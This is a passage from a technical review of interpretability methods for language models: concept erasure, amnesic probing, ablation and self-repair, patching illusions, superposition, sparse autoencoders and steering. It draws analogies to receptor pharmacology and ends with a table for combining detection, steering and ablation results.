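where *r* is the original reading, *r*′ is the reading after the intervention, and *m* is the midpoint between the two statements, here 5. An untouched reading has a *λ* of 1, the midpoint has 0, and the reading of the opposite statement has −1. Setting the true statement's reading to zero gives a *λ* of −5, so it ends up far beyond an ordinary false statement. For the false statement *λ* is +5, which exaggerates the feature instead of removing it. Subtracting *v* · (*x* − *μ*) times *v*, where *μ* is the average activation, avoids this by setting every reading to the average.

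### Concept erasure

A new probe can sometimes still read the feature after a centred projection. In the earlier example with correlated noise, invented and real names differed by (1, 0) on average, and the best probe, (1, −0.9), had an AUROC of 0.95. Projecting out that probe's direction leaves the two averages 0.67 apart, and a new probe reaches an AUROC of 0.63.

*LEACE* (2023) gives the exact condition for success. No linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if, and only if, all groups have the same average activation. The paper then derives the erasure that meets this condition with the smallest average squared change to the activations. For a feature with two values, its formula reduces to

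$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot (x - \mu)}{w \cdot \Delta\mu}\,\Delta\mu$$

where *w* is the best linear probe and Δμ is the mean difference. The erasure uses the probe to measure how much of the feature is present, then subtracts that amount along the mean difference. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, it reads with the filter and removes the pattern.

If half the names in the example are invented, this replaces the first coordinate with 0.5 plus 0.9 times the second. The average squared change is 0.44, compared with 1.25 for setting the first coordinate to its average. The smaller edit preserves the variation that the two coordinates share, which later layers may use for something else. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that projecting out the mean difference is equally good when the activations average zero and vary equally in all directions.

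*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even when erasing a feature makes two groups' average scores equal, a linear score can still help tell the groups apart, as measured by AUROC. Suppose that after erasure the score is always 0 for real names, while for invented names it is 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both groups average 0, but a random invented name scores higher than a random real one 90% of the time. A later layer that responds only to positive scores could use this difference.

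### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced erasure as a test of whether a model uses the information a probe detects. They removed grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. To erase a property, they trained a probe, projected out its directions, and repeated this with new probes until one did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

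In the main experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy without any removal was 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without random directions | Word accuracy without the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
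| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The probes could detect where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not lower the model's accuracy at predicting words. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the drop in word-prediction accuracy, although with so few properties only a very strong correlation would have been detectable.

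The result for grammatical relations shows why the random control matters. Removing them lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting words by 87 points, but removing 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations at random lowered it by 82. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the test with the target words hidden, accuracy was 4.7% after either kind of removal. They concluded that BERT uses grammatical relations to predict words, but by their own criterion the test with hidden words gives no evidence of this.

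The kinds of errors that follow an erasure can also show whether it removed the intended feature. When BERT had to predict hidden words, erasing part-of-speech information cut its accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. It replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". A loss of grammatical information should have this effect, because grammar narrows the choice of a conjunction to a few words but leaves thousands of possible nouns.

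When *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech test, its method removed 17 dimensions and the older one removed 360. The older method had its largest effect at layer 6, while the LEACE method had a mild effect up to layer 8 and its largest at layer 11. Removing too much can therefore give a wrong idea of where the model uses a feature.

### Detection, steering and ablation in the same models

In 2026 an independent researcher ran all three tests on refusal and sycophancy in several model families, using mean differences and the weights of logistic-regression probes as the directions. Steering reduced the behaviour in every case, and stronger steering reduced it more. Detection reached an AUROC of at least 0.91 on held-out examples for every direction except the mean difference for refusal in Mistral-7B, which scored 0.49. Ablation, which the researcher used to test whether the behaviour depends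 on the direction, was much less reliable.

| Model and behaviour | Ablating the mean difference | Ablating the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | less refusal | less refusal |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | less sycophancy | no detectable effect |
| Gemma-2, refusal | refusal up 3 points | less refusal |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | failed | failed at three of four checkpoints |

Confounding is the proposed explanation for the mean difference's failures. Suppose one coordinate drives the behaviour, another tracks how formal the prompt is, and the two training groups differ by (1, 3). The mean difference then points mostly towards formality. Steering along it still works, because each unit of steering moves the first coordinate by 0.32. But if a new prompt raises only the first coordinate, ablating the mean difference turns (1, 0) into (0.9, −0.3), so 90% of the signal that drives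 the behaviour remains.

This explanation needs an extra assumption. If a prompt raises both coordinates in the same proportion as the training examples did, ablation turns (1, 3) into (0, 0) and removes the whole signal. Projecting out the difference between two groups' means always makes those means equal. A confound can therefore explain a failed ablation only if the test prompts, or the tokens the model writes in reply, contain it in a different proportion, or if the behaviour depends on something other than the average reading. The slight rise in Gemma's refusals may also have another cause, because the ablation set the reading to zero, which may not have been neutral.

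The researcher found some direct evidence of confounding by removing the direction in which examples of the same group varied most and then recomputing the mean difference. In Gemma, the new direction was 57° from the original, and ablating the new one lowered refusals by 17 points. In the two Llama cases, where ablating the ordinary mean difference had worked, the direction hardly changed. Using the size of this change to choose between the original and new directions gave a working ablation in 17 of 22 cases. The cut-off came from the same 22 cases, so it may not work for other features.

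Ablation and steering can also disagree in the opposite direction. In a medical case discussed with the verdict, erasing the feature does damage, but steering with it fails.

### Why a null result is ambiguous

If ablating a feature changes nothing, the model may not use the feature, or it may have another copy. Suppose a model holds two copies of "invented", each equal to 1 for invented names and 0 for real ones, and declines to answer when their sum is above 0.5. For an invented name, removing either copy lowers the sum from 2 to 1, so the model still declines. Similarly, a tissue with spare receptors can lose some of them and still respond fully. Removing both copies lowers the sum to 0, and the model no longer declines.

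Later layers can also restore information that a researcher has removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy, compared with 17 to 46 points after an erasure in the second half of the network. The method removes only what linear probes can detect, so later layers may have rebuilt the information from whatever remained encoded nonlinearly.

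One remedy is to erase the feature at every layer. *LEACE* describes doing this one layer at a time, fitting each erasure to activations that earlier erasures have already changed. In LLaMA-7B, erasing part-of-speech information this way raised the loss on ordinary text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions did not raise it. In Pythia-12B, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, above the 2.66 that comes from guessing each token by its overall frequency. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do better than that, so the erasure probably did other damage.

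Models can also compensate for the loss of whole components, an effect researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed the output of one attention layer at a time from a seven-billion-parameter model as it recalled facts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the model's preferred answer. For most prompts and layers, removing a layer changed that answer's score by less than the layer had directly contributed.

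Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between an attention head's direct contribution to a token's score and the drop in that score when the head is removed. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in the later layers of several model families on ordinary text, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. Removing a helpful head sometimes raised the score.

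They estimate that perhaps 30% of self-repair comes from normalisation, the step in which the model divides the final activation by its size before computing token scores. If removing a head shrinks the activation, dividing by the smaller size enlarges everything that remains. With *S* for the size before removal and *S*′ for the size after it,

$$\text{change in score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\times\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\times\text{change in the head's contribution}$$

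If a token has a score of 15, a head contributes 0.5 to it, and removing the head makes *S*/*S*′ equal to 1.02, the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% difference in size offsets more than half of the loss, even though no other component has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation, but *Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes it to the constant opposition between components described earlier. The researchers studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to different values of *λ* and measured how much each of 81 directions in later components contributed to the correct verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a straight line:

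$$\text{contribution} = \text{baseline} + \gamma\lambda$$

The slope *γ* was negative for 52 of the 68 directions, so these 52 supported the verdict more, or opposed it less, as the main neurons' signal weakened. Lines fitted at three values of *λ* predicted the contributions at two others with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range. This supports steady opposition rather than a backup that switches on at some point. The researchers had chosen the original 81 directions for their links to words for truth and falsehood, so opposition may be less common elsewhere. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two estimates come from different tasks and measures.

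*Conditional Co-Ablation* shows how much a single ablation can miss. Removing the three main attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names has little effect, but removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals. In the intact model, a completely dormant backup looks the same as an irrelevant component. The method therefore removes the main heads first, then looks for components whose removal has become more damaging. It ranked the known backups above other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model.

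Because of self-repair, ablation can underestimate how much a feature contributes in an ordinary run. This is not a problem for a developer who only wants to know whether erasing the feature will change behaviour, because that depends on the net effect, including any compensation. A null result is more convincing if the researcher has erased the feature at every layer, checked with new probes that it has not come back, and measured log-odds, which can reveal a shift too small to change the answer.

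### Patches that create a pathway

Ablation can miss a feature that the model uses, and activation patching along a single direction can make an unused feature appear to be used. Suppose activations have two coordinates, *u* and *v*. The first, *u*, is 1 for invented names and −1 for real ones, but later layers use only *v*, which is always 0. These activations therefore cannot make the model's answer depend on whether the name is invented.

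A researcher now patches from an invented name, (1, 0), into a real one, (−1, 0), along the direction (1, 1)/√2. The two readings are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the patch adds √2 times the direction:

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

The patch raises the coordinate *v* from 0 to 1, and the output changes. The researcher may conclude that the patched direction carries the feature to the answer, although the model never uses that path on ordinary text. Patching either coordinate alone doesn't change the output, because later layers don't use *u*, and *v* stays at 0.

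Patching the whole activation exposes the mistake, because it gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged. The rest of the activation cancels the false effect, because patching along (1, −1)/√2 gives (0, −1), which moves the output equally far the other way. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching directions at right angles add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole activation only when the other directions move the output the opposite way.

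*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* reports such a case in GPT-2 small. The model completes sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to someone. The right answer is "Mary". The researchers used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it has a chosen effect. Here the effect was to make the model prefer "John". They trained one direction in the hidden units of an MLP and another in the residual stream. The table shows how much each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name is ahead on average.

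| Patch | MLP hidden units | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that the next components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP result resembles the worked case. Most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix cancels, and patching all the hidden units slightly strengthens the right answer. The researchers even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They regard the residual-stream direction as genuine, since its effect hardly depends on a part that the model doesn't read.

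Even the residual-stream direction had a larger effect than the whole activation, possibly because of how it was trained. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that directions trained to make the new answer as likely as possible usually have a larger effect than the whole activation. In one film-review task, a direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Training the direction to match the effect of replacing the entire input removed most of the excess. A trained direction's effect should therefore be reported alongside the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place, and a larger effect is not stronger evidence that the model relies on the feature.

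### The reply, and what remains of each side

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the label "illusion". Their main argument concerns the small network with three hidden units described earlier. For an input *x* the units hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the third unit carries the signal. The original paper had tested for an illusion by removing the part of a direction that the output cancels. Wu and colleagues applied this test to the third unit itself:

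$$(0, 0, 1) = (0, -0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)$$

The output weights cancel the first part, and patching along the second part has only 20% of the original effect. The unit that the original paper treats as genuine therefore fails the test.

They also criticised the experiments. The MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A large percentage reduction in the right name's lead can leave the answer unchanged. For example, if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the wrong name gains the difference, the lead halves but the right name is still more likely. In another experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, the original researchers had trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction may simply force one particular answer.

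The argument about the three-unit network holds. Comparing the supposedly illusory direction with the whole activation doesn't help there either, because both have the same effect as the third unit. Wu and colleagues describe the network as computing *x* − *x* + *x*, in which two copies of the input cancel and a third remains. Which copy counts as the real one depends on the choice of coordinates, as the original paper also acknowledged. A direction therefore shouldn't be rejected just because it loses its effect when its unread part is removed.

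The result for GPT-2's MLP does not depend on that choice. Patching all the hidden units did not move the answer towards the wrong name, so the MLP's net contribution in ordinary runs did not favour the switch, even if some of its parts did. Overfitting to one example is not a good explanation either, because the test sentences used new names and templates. The original paper reports that the order of the names is clearly readable in the MLP's hidden units, but mainly along the part of the direction that the output matrix cancels. Wu and colleagues instead conclude from the low rate of changed answers that the units carry hardly any information about the order. Neither side thinks this MLP contributes much to the choice of name in ordinary runs, but they disagree about what to call a patch that has an effect there anyway.

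The dispute leaves open how often patches work through pathways that the model does not normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, and gave constructed examples in which this activates a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models so they could tell which patches used them. Without a patch, the pathways were inactive on every test prompt. On a pronoun task, when a pathway drove individual units outside their usual range, 81% to 100% of the successful patches along newly trained directions got most of their effect from that pathway.

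Distance from natural activations at the patched layer did not reveal these false successes. On the pronoun task, they were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen detected them better by holding each MLP unit in later layers within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measuring how much of the patch's effect disappeared. This identified most false successes when individual units had left their usual range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of units was unusual.

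Liu and Chen then applied the test to the original models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on units outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% in one test of subject–verb agreement, where they had deliberately kept the trained direction away from the one that normally carries the information. Trained patches thus readily use a hidden pathway if there is one, but Liu and Chen found little sign of this in the smaller models. These experiments patched the residual stream, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in an MLP's hidden units, where the disputed GPT-2 result arose.

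## Where features do not behave like binding sites

A receptor is a molecule that researchers can isolate and count, but a feature has no such physical boundary. Researchers who use steering, ablation or patching still treat a direction as something they can change on its own, as a selective drug acts on one kind of receptor.

### Overlapping directions

A space with *m* dimensions has room for only *m* mutually orthogonal directions. Language models appear to represent many more features than that, so some feature directions have to overlap, which is called superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that some decoder can still recover each feature accurately. Overlap conflicts with the convenient assumption in steering that feature directions are orthogonal, so that changing one leaves the others untouched. *Understanding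 Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls this assumption disentanglement.

Suppose the direction for "invented" is (1, 0) and the direction for "foreign" is (0.3, 0.954), so their cosine is 0.3. A name with 2 units of "invented" and 1 unit of "foreign" has the activation (2.3, 0.954).

| | Reading of "invented" | Reading of "foreign" |
|---|---|---|
| Amount present | 2 | 1 |
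| Original activation | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| After a push of 5 along "invented" | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| After ablating "invented" | 0 | 0.91 |

Each feature's reading includes some of the other feature even before the researcher intervenes. The push raises the reading of "foreign" by 1.5. Ablation removes "invented", but also removes 9% of "foreign".

A researcher who knows about the overlap can avoid the side effect by removing the first direction's component along the second. A push of 5 along what remains, rescaled to length one, raises "invented" by 4.77 and leaves "foreign" unchanged. This works for a few neighbours, but not for every feature at once. If the feature directions span the whole space, any push changes at least one reading.

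The overlap that superposition forces on a model can be small. For *d* directions of length one in *m* dimensions, Shi and colleagues give the lower bound

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (v_i \cdot v_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m}$$

If GPT-2 small represented 49,152 features in its 768 dimensions, the typical cosine between two of them would be at least 0.036. A cosine of 0.3 therefore probably has a cause other than limited space, such as related meanings. But small overlaps add up. A push of length one along a feature's direction would change that feature's reading by 1, and the squared changes in all the other readings would add up to about 63 on average.

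Whether these changes matter depends on the later layers. If a later layer responds only to "foreign" readings of at least 1, the reading of 0.6 produced by 2 units of "invented" on their own has no effect on it. Steering with 5 units produces a reading of 1.5, which does affect it. Strong steering can therefore activate neighbours that the same feature never activates in ordinary text.

Drugs have side effects for a similar reason, since most bind to more than one kind of receptor. But a low dose can make a drug selective. A drug with a dissociation constant of 1 nM at its target and 100 nM at another receptor occupies 50% of the target and 1% of the other receptor when its concentration is 1 nM. At 100 nM, it occupies 99% of the target and 50% of the other receptor. In contrast, a push along "invented" changes the reading of "foreign" by 0.3 times as much as the reading of "invented" at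 every strength, so weak steering is more selective only if later layers do not respond to small readings.

Overlap also affects how researchers find directions. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that a direction estimated from a limited set of contrasting examples can include other features that happen to occur with the target.

### No agreed list of features

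Sparse autoencoders do not supply the missing list of sites, because different dictionaries contain different sets of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for GPT-2 small. Adding some features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed information. Other features duplicated what was already there.

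Larger dictionaries combine features as well as adding missing ones. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can have six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, so that only one is active. Training penalises active features, so it favours the nine combined features. Leask and colleagues found signs of this by training a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. A feature for "Einstein", for example, broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". With about four parts per feature, the second autoencoder explained 55% of the variance in the directions.

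The same penalty causes absorption, which *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied using the first letters of words. Suppose one feature stands for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but if the direction of the "short" feature also includes the direction for S, the "starts with S" feature can stay inactive without making the reconstruction worse. This happened in Gemma-2-2B, where a feature that was active on most words beginning with S was inactive on "short". Ablating the feature for "short" lowered the score of the correct letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6, while ablating any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. A researcher who ablated only the "starts with S" feature would have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't use the first letter of this word.

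Absorption was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, with average rates up to about 35%. Narrow dictionaries have the opposite problem of merging features that often occur together. Shi and colleagues also describe a test on artificial data with two underlying features. A dictionary with 1,000 features scored better on the training objective than the best dictionary with two, so splitting is not good evidence that a model makes finer distinctions.

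*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that the features also vary between training runs. How much they vary depends on the dictionary. Leask and colleagues trained two small dictionaries from different starting points and found a close match for 94% of the features. According to Shi and colleagues, work from 2026 found that the features that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The features that don't reappear have weak effects individually, but the region of activation space they occupy together does reappear.

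In another 2026 experiment, researchers froze part of the dictionary at random values or barely let its directions move during training. These dictionaries scored 0.87 on a test of how well verbal descriptions predict when features are active, compared with 0.90 for normally trained ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for the normal ones. But a random dictionary was markedly worse at controlling how GPT-2 chooses between two names, so training the directions matters for some purposes.

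Without an agreed list, nobody can count a feature's sites. Furchgott's method requires the fraction of receptors that survive treatment. The equivalent for features, such as "half of the features for S", has no fixed meaning because another dictionary would divide them differently. Tests of a single probe are less affected, since they require only a direction, not a complete list.

### Features that are curves

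Some features have no single direction. Models often represent the days of the week in order around a loop. Suppose the loop is a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and the other days following at equal angles. A probe along Monday's direction gives Tuesday and Sunday the same reading, 0.62, so telling all seven days apart requires both dimensions.

Steering also behaves strangely. The table shows what happens to an activation for Wednesday as a researcher pushes it towards Monday.

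| Strength | Activation | Closest day by angle | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.22, 0.97) | Wednesday | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | (1.28, 0.97) | Tuesday | 1.6 |
| 3 | (2.78, 0.97) | Monday | 2.9 |

The moderate push produces Tuesday, while the strong one produces Monday but moves the activation almost three times as far from the centre as any day's natural activation.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared steering Llama 3.1 8B along straight and curved paths. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted a curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, in a straight line or along the curve. The model's answers passed through the intermediate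 days in order along the curve, but on the straight line probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle of the straight line, some unrelated words became more likely than any day.

They also measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model gives without steering.

| Task | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
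| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The straight and curved paths start and end at the same natural activations, so a straight push is enough to replace Tuesday with Friday if it goes the whole way. The curve matters for intermediate values, and fitting it requires labelled examples of many of them.

Steering can do damage that doesn't show in the average. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a model that was predicting numbers from a normal distribution, aiming to move the mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Straight-line steering reached the right mean but spread the predictions too widely.

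A neat shape is only evidence that the information is present. Shi and colleagues point out that GPT-2 small represents the days of the week as clean circles but answers only 8 of 49 questions about them correctly. The days also might not be a two-dimensional feature, because compressing many correlated one-dimensional features can produce a similar circle.

Some of the trouble with dictionaries may arise because concepts can lie along curves. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders often cover a curve with many features, each active on one stretch of it. They suggest that different training runs can divide the same curve in different but equally valid ways, and that steering with one of these features pushes activations off the curve.

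A binding site's occupancy is a single number between 0 and 1, but the state of a curved feature is a position. A single steering strength therefore can't describe a change in it. To measure a response curve, the researcher has to choose a path and plot behaviour against distance along it.

### The same direction in another context

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe in Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. In some training examples, they told the model that it was "opposite day", so that the probe would not simply detect the answer the model was expected to give. They then had the model process a prewritten conversation in which it praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god.

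After this conversation, the probe rated false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones. The model's accuracy on these questions fell from 78% to zero. On general science questions, the probe still ranked the answers correctly, and the model's accuracy fell only from 99% to 95%. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings alternated as the speaker changed. Stories presented as fiction had much less effect, and a model with four billion parameters showed little change.

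The probe still worked on general questions, so its direction had kept at least some of its meaning. Particular statements had moved from one side to the other as the model's answers changed. The probe may have been tracking the position the model was acting out, which would make it a poor lie detector but possibly a good guide to behaviour.

In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along one direction could have opposite effects on behaviour at different points in a conversation. A drug's effect usually varies between tissues in size, but here the sign changed. Shafran and Geva's alignment can also change sign. However, Lampinen and colleagues tested few conversations and steered at different tokens from the ones they probed, so their probing and steering results may have different causes.

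The effect of steering also varies between prompts. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to overlapping concepts. It defines the ideal push for each prompt as the one that leads to fluent text expressing the concept. A general steering vector differs from this ideal by some mixture of other concepts. Because the concepts overlap, different mixtures can add up to the same vector, and some of them help while others interfere. In this theory, a researcher can estimate the size of the deviation but not whether it will help. Steering results should therefore include the number of prompts for which behaviour moved in the intended direction, as well as the average effect.

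### Reading without disturbing

The differences described so far make a model harder to test than a receptor, but being able to read an activation without changing it makes testing easier.

Binding changes a receptor, so an agonist's measured affinity depends partly on its efficacy, as Higham and Colquhoun explained. In the muscle receptor that Indurthi and colleagues studied, acetylcholine's dissociation constant is 174 µM when the channel is closed and 29 nM when it is open, a 6,000-fold difference. Ehlert (2015), in *Functional studies cast light on receptor states*, describes measured affinity as a weighted average of the affinities for the two shapes, an average that neither shape actually has.

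Reading a feature with a probe has no such consequence, so the feature's influence on the output can't affect the probe's score. The score and the influence can therefore be completely unrelated, as they were for coordinate *a* in the two-coordinate model.

Some of this advantage comes from comparing a probe with a binding assay, when a probe is more like a blood test. But because researchers can record every step of a model's computation, they can also measure how later layers respond to a direction, which is the closer counterpart of affinity. Suppose one unit along direction P changes the next layer's output by 0.1, and the layers after that multiply the change by 5. For direction Q, the figures are 5 and 0.1. Both directions change the final score by 0.5, so they look the same at the output, as drugs X and Y did. Researchers can tell them apart by recording the next layer's output in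 a single run. For most receptors, no instrument can separate the steps in this way.

In a real model, the activation reaches many components at once, and part of it bypasses each layer through the residual stream. Each component has its own sensitivity to the activation, which varies with the prompt. The researcher can observe these steps, but there are too many to summarise in one constant.

### Allosteric ligands

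Receptors themselves can bind more than one ligand at a time. An allosteric ligand binds at a different place from the main ligand and changes how that ligand binds or acts. Ehlert gives the example of a receptor that is rarely active by itself, an agonist that binds the active shape 3,000 times as strongly as the inactive one, and an allosteric ligand that binds it three times as strongly. At concentrations high enough to fill the sites, each ligand multiplies the odds that the receptor is active.

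| Ligands bound | Odds of being active | Share of receptors active |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| Allosteric ligand | 0.0003 | 0.03% |
| Agonist | 0.3 | 23% |
| Both | 0.9 | 47% |

The allosteric ligand has almost no visible effect alone, but it doubles the agonist's effect. It acts exactly as if it tripled the odds that the receptor is active with nothing bound.

Two steering directions can appear to cooperate even when their effects on the log-odds only add, because adding log-odds multiplies the odds. For example, a behaviour with a probability of 1% has log-odds of −4.6. If one push adds 2 to the log-odds and another adds 3, they raise the probability to 7% and 17% separately and to 60% together. This looks like cooperation on the probability scale, but the first push only changes the starting point, and the second adds 3 to the log-odds either way.

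To test whether two directions interact, a researcher can steer along each one alone and then along both together, and check whether the two separate changes in log-odds sum to the combined change. If they don't, one direction has changed how the model responds to the other. Models do contain such interactions between components; the backup heads in GPT-2 are an example. Allostery therefore has a counterpart in models, but the idea of a second site does not apply, because any two directions could interact.

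### Biased agonism

A biased agonist favours some of a receptor's signalling pathways over others. Comparing maximum responses, as in the furanylfentanyl experiments, is not enough to show bias, because one pathway may amplify weak signals more. Ehlert describes how to remove this problem by dividing one drug's *τ*/*K*<sub>A</sub> by the other's for each pathway. If the ratio differs between pathways, at least one of the drugs is biased.

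In the operational model, *τ*/*K*<sub>A</sub> is proportional to the slope of the response curve at low doses, so the comparison does not require a maximum response. When Ehlert removed the four highest responses from each simulated curve, he could not estimate affinity or efficacy separately, but his estimate of the ratio stayed close to its true value.

The same calculation works for steering, where text often becomes incoherent before the curve levels off. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) concerns two behaviours that should respond differently: giving in to a user without good reason, and changing an answer for a good reason. Suppose three directions change the log-odds of these behaviours by the following amounts per unit of strength.

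| Direction | Giving in without reason | Changing with good reason | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 2 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 2 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 6 |

Direction 2 seems to do less harm than direction 1, but it is only half as strong. Only direction 3 is selective, affecting the behaviour the researcher wants to suppress three times as strongly as it affects other behaviours.

Biased agonism thus has a close counterpart in models. A chemist has to find another molecule to avoid it, but a researcher can try subtracting the overlap between the two directions, as in the example with a cosine of 0.3. The sycophancy paper explores this correction for its two behaviours. Subtraction makes the directions orthogonal, but the later layers may still link the behaviours, so the researcher has to measure the slopes again.

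### Dependence on tissue

A drug's measured affinity and efficacy change with the amount of G protein in the cell, and the effect of steering changes with the setting, as Pinto's comparison of chat and agents showed. This is the most obvious of the three parallels, but pharmacologists can better predict the changes. Ehlert notes that a ligand's affinities for the active and inactive shapes of the receptor stay the same when the amount of G protein changes. Because *τ* also rises in proportion to the number of receptors, a result in one cell line helps to predict the response in another. Researchers have not found a similar constant for a steering direction, and Pinto's method for predicting shifts between settings proved unreliable.

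## Combining the tests into a verdict

Detection, steering and ablation can each succeed or fail, which gives eight patterns. In the table, "read" means the probe passed its controls on new examples. "Steering" means pushing along the direction changed the behaviour more than random pushes did, while the text stayed coherent. "Ablation" means erasing the direction changed the behaviour more than erasing other directions did.

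| Read | Steering | Ablation | Conclusion supported | Alternative still to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model uses this direction to produce the behaviour | The direction includes a second feature that has the effect |
| Yes | Yes | No | The direction can change the behaviour, but ordinary runs do not depend on it | A second copy or self-repair hid the dependence |
| Yes | No | Yes | The behaviour depends on something along the direction, but a fixed push does not control it | Erasure did general damage, or the push had the wrong strength, layer or token |
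| Yes | No | No | The feature is readable, with no sign that the model uses it | The model uses the feature along another direction |
| No | Yes | Yes | The direction drives the behaviour, but the feature's label does not fit it | The probe had too few examples or read the wrong token |
| No | Yes | No | The push supplies something the model lacked, such as an instruction | The push opens a pathway that ordinary runs do not use |
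| No | No | Yes | The direction matters for a reason unrelated to the feature | Erasure moved activations outside their natural range |
| No | No | No | There is no evidence of the feature at this layer and token | The feature is elsewhere, or only a nonlinear probe can read it |

Showing that a direction does not drive behaviour takes more data than showing that it does. Suppose steering raises the refusal rate from 10% to 12%, with 200 prompts in each condition. The 95% interval for the change runs from about −4 to +8 percentage points, so the direction might still nearly double the refusal rate.

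### A medical case

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer 10,178 medical exam questions ten times each. Liu labelled a wrong answer "overthinking" if it was longer than 200 tokens and the model got the same question right at least six times. More than 99% of all wrong answers were that long, so in practice the label means an error on a question that the model usually gets right. These made up 31% of all errors, and they look like good candidates for steering because the model can evidently find the right answer.

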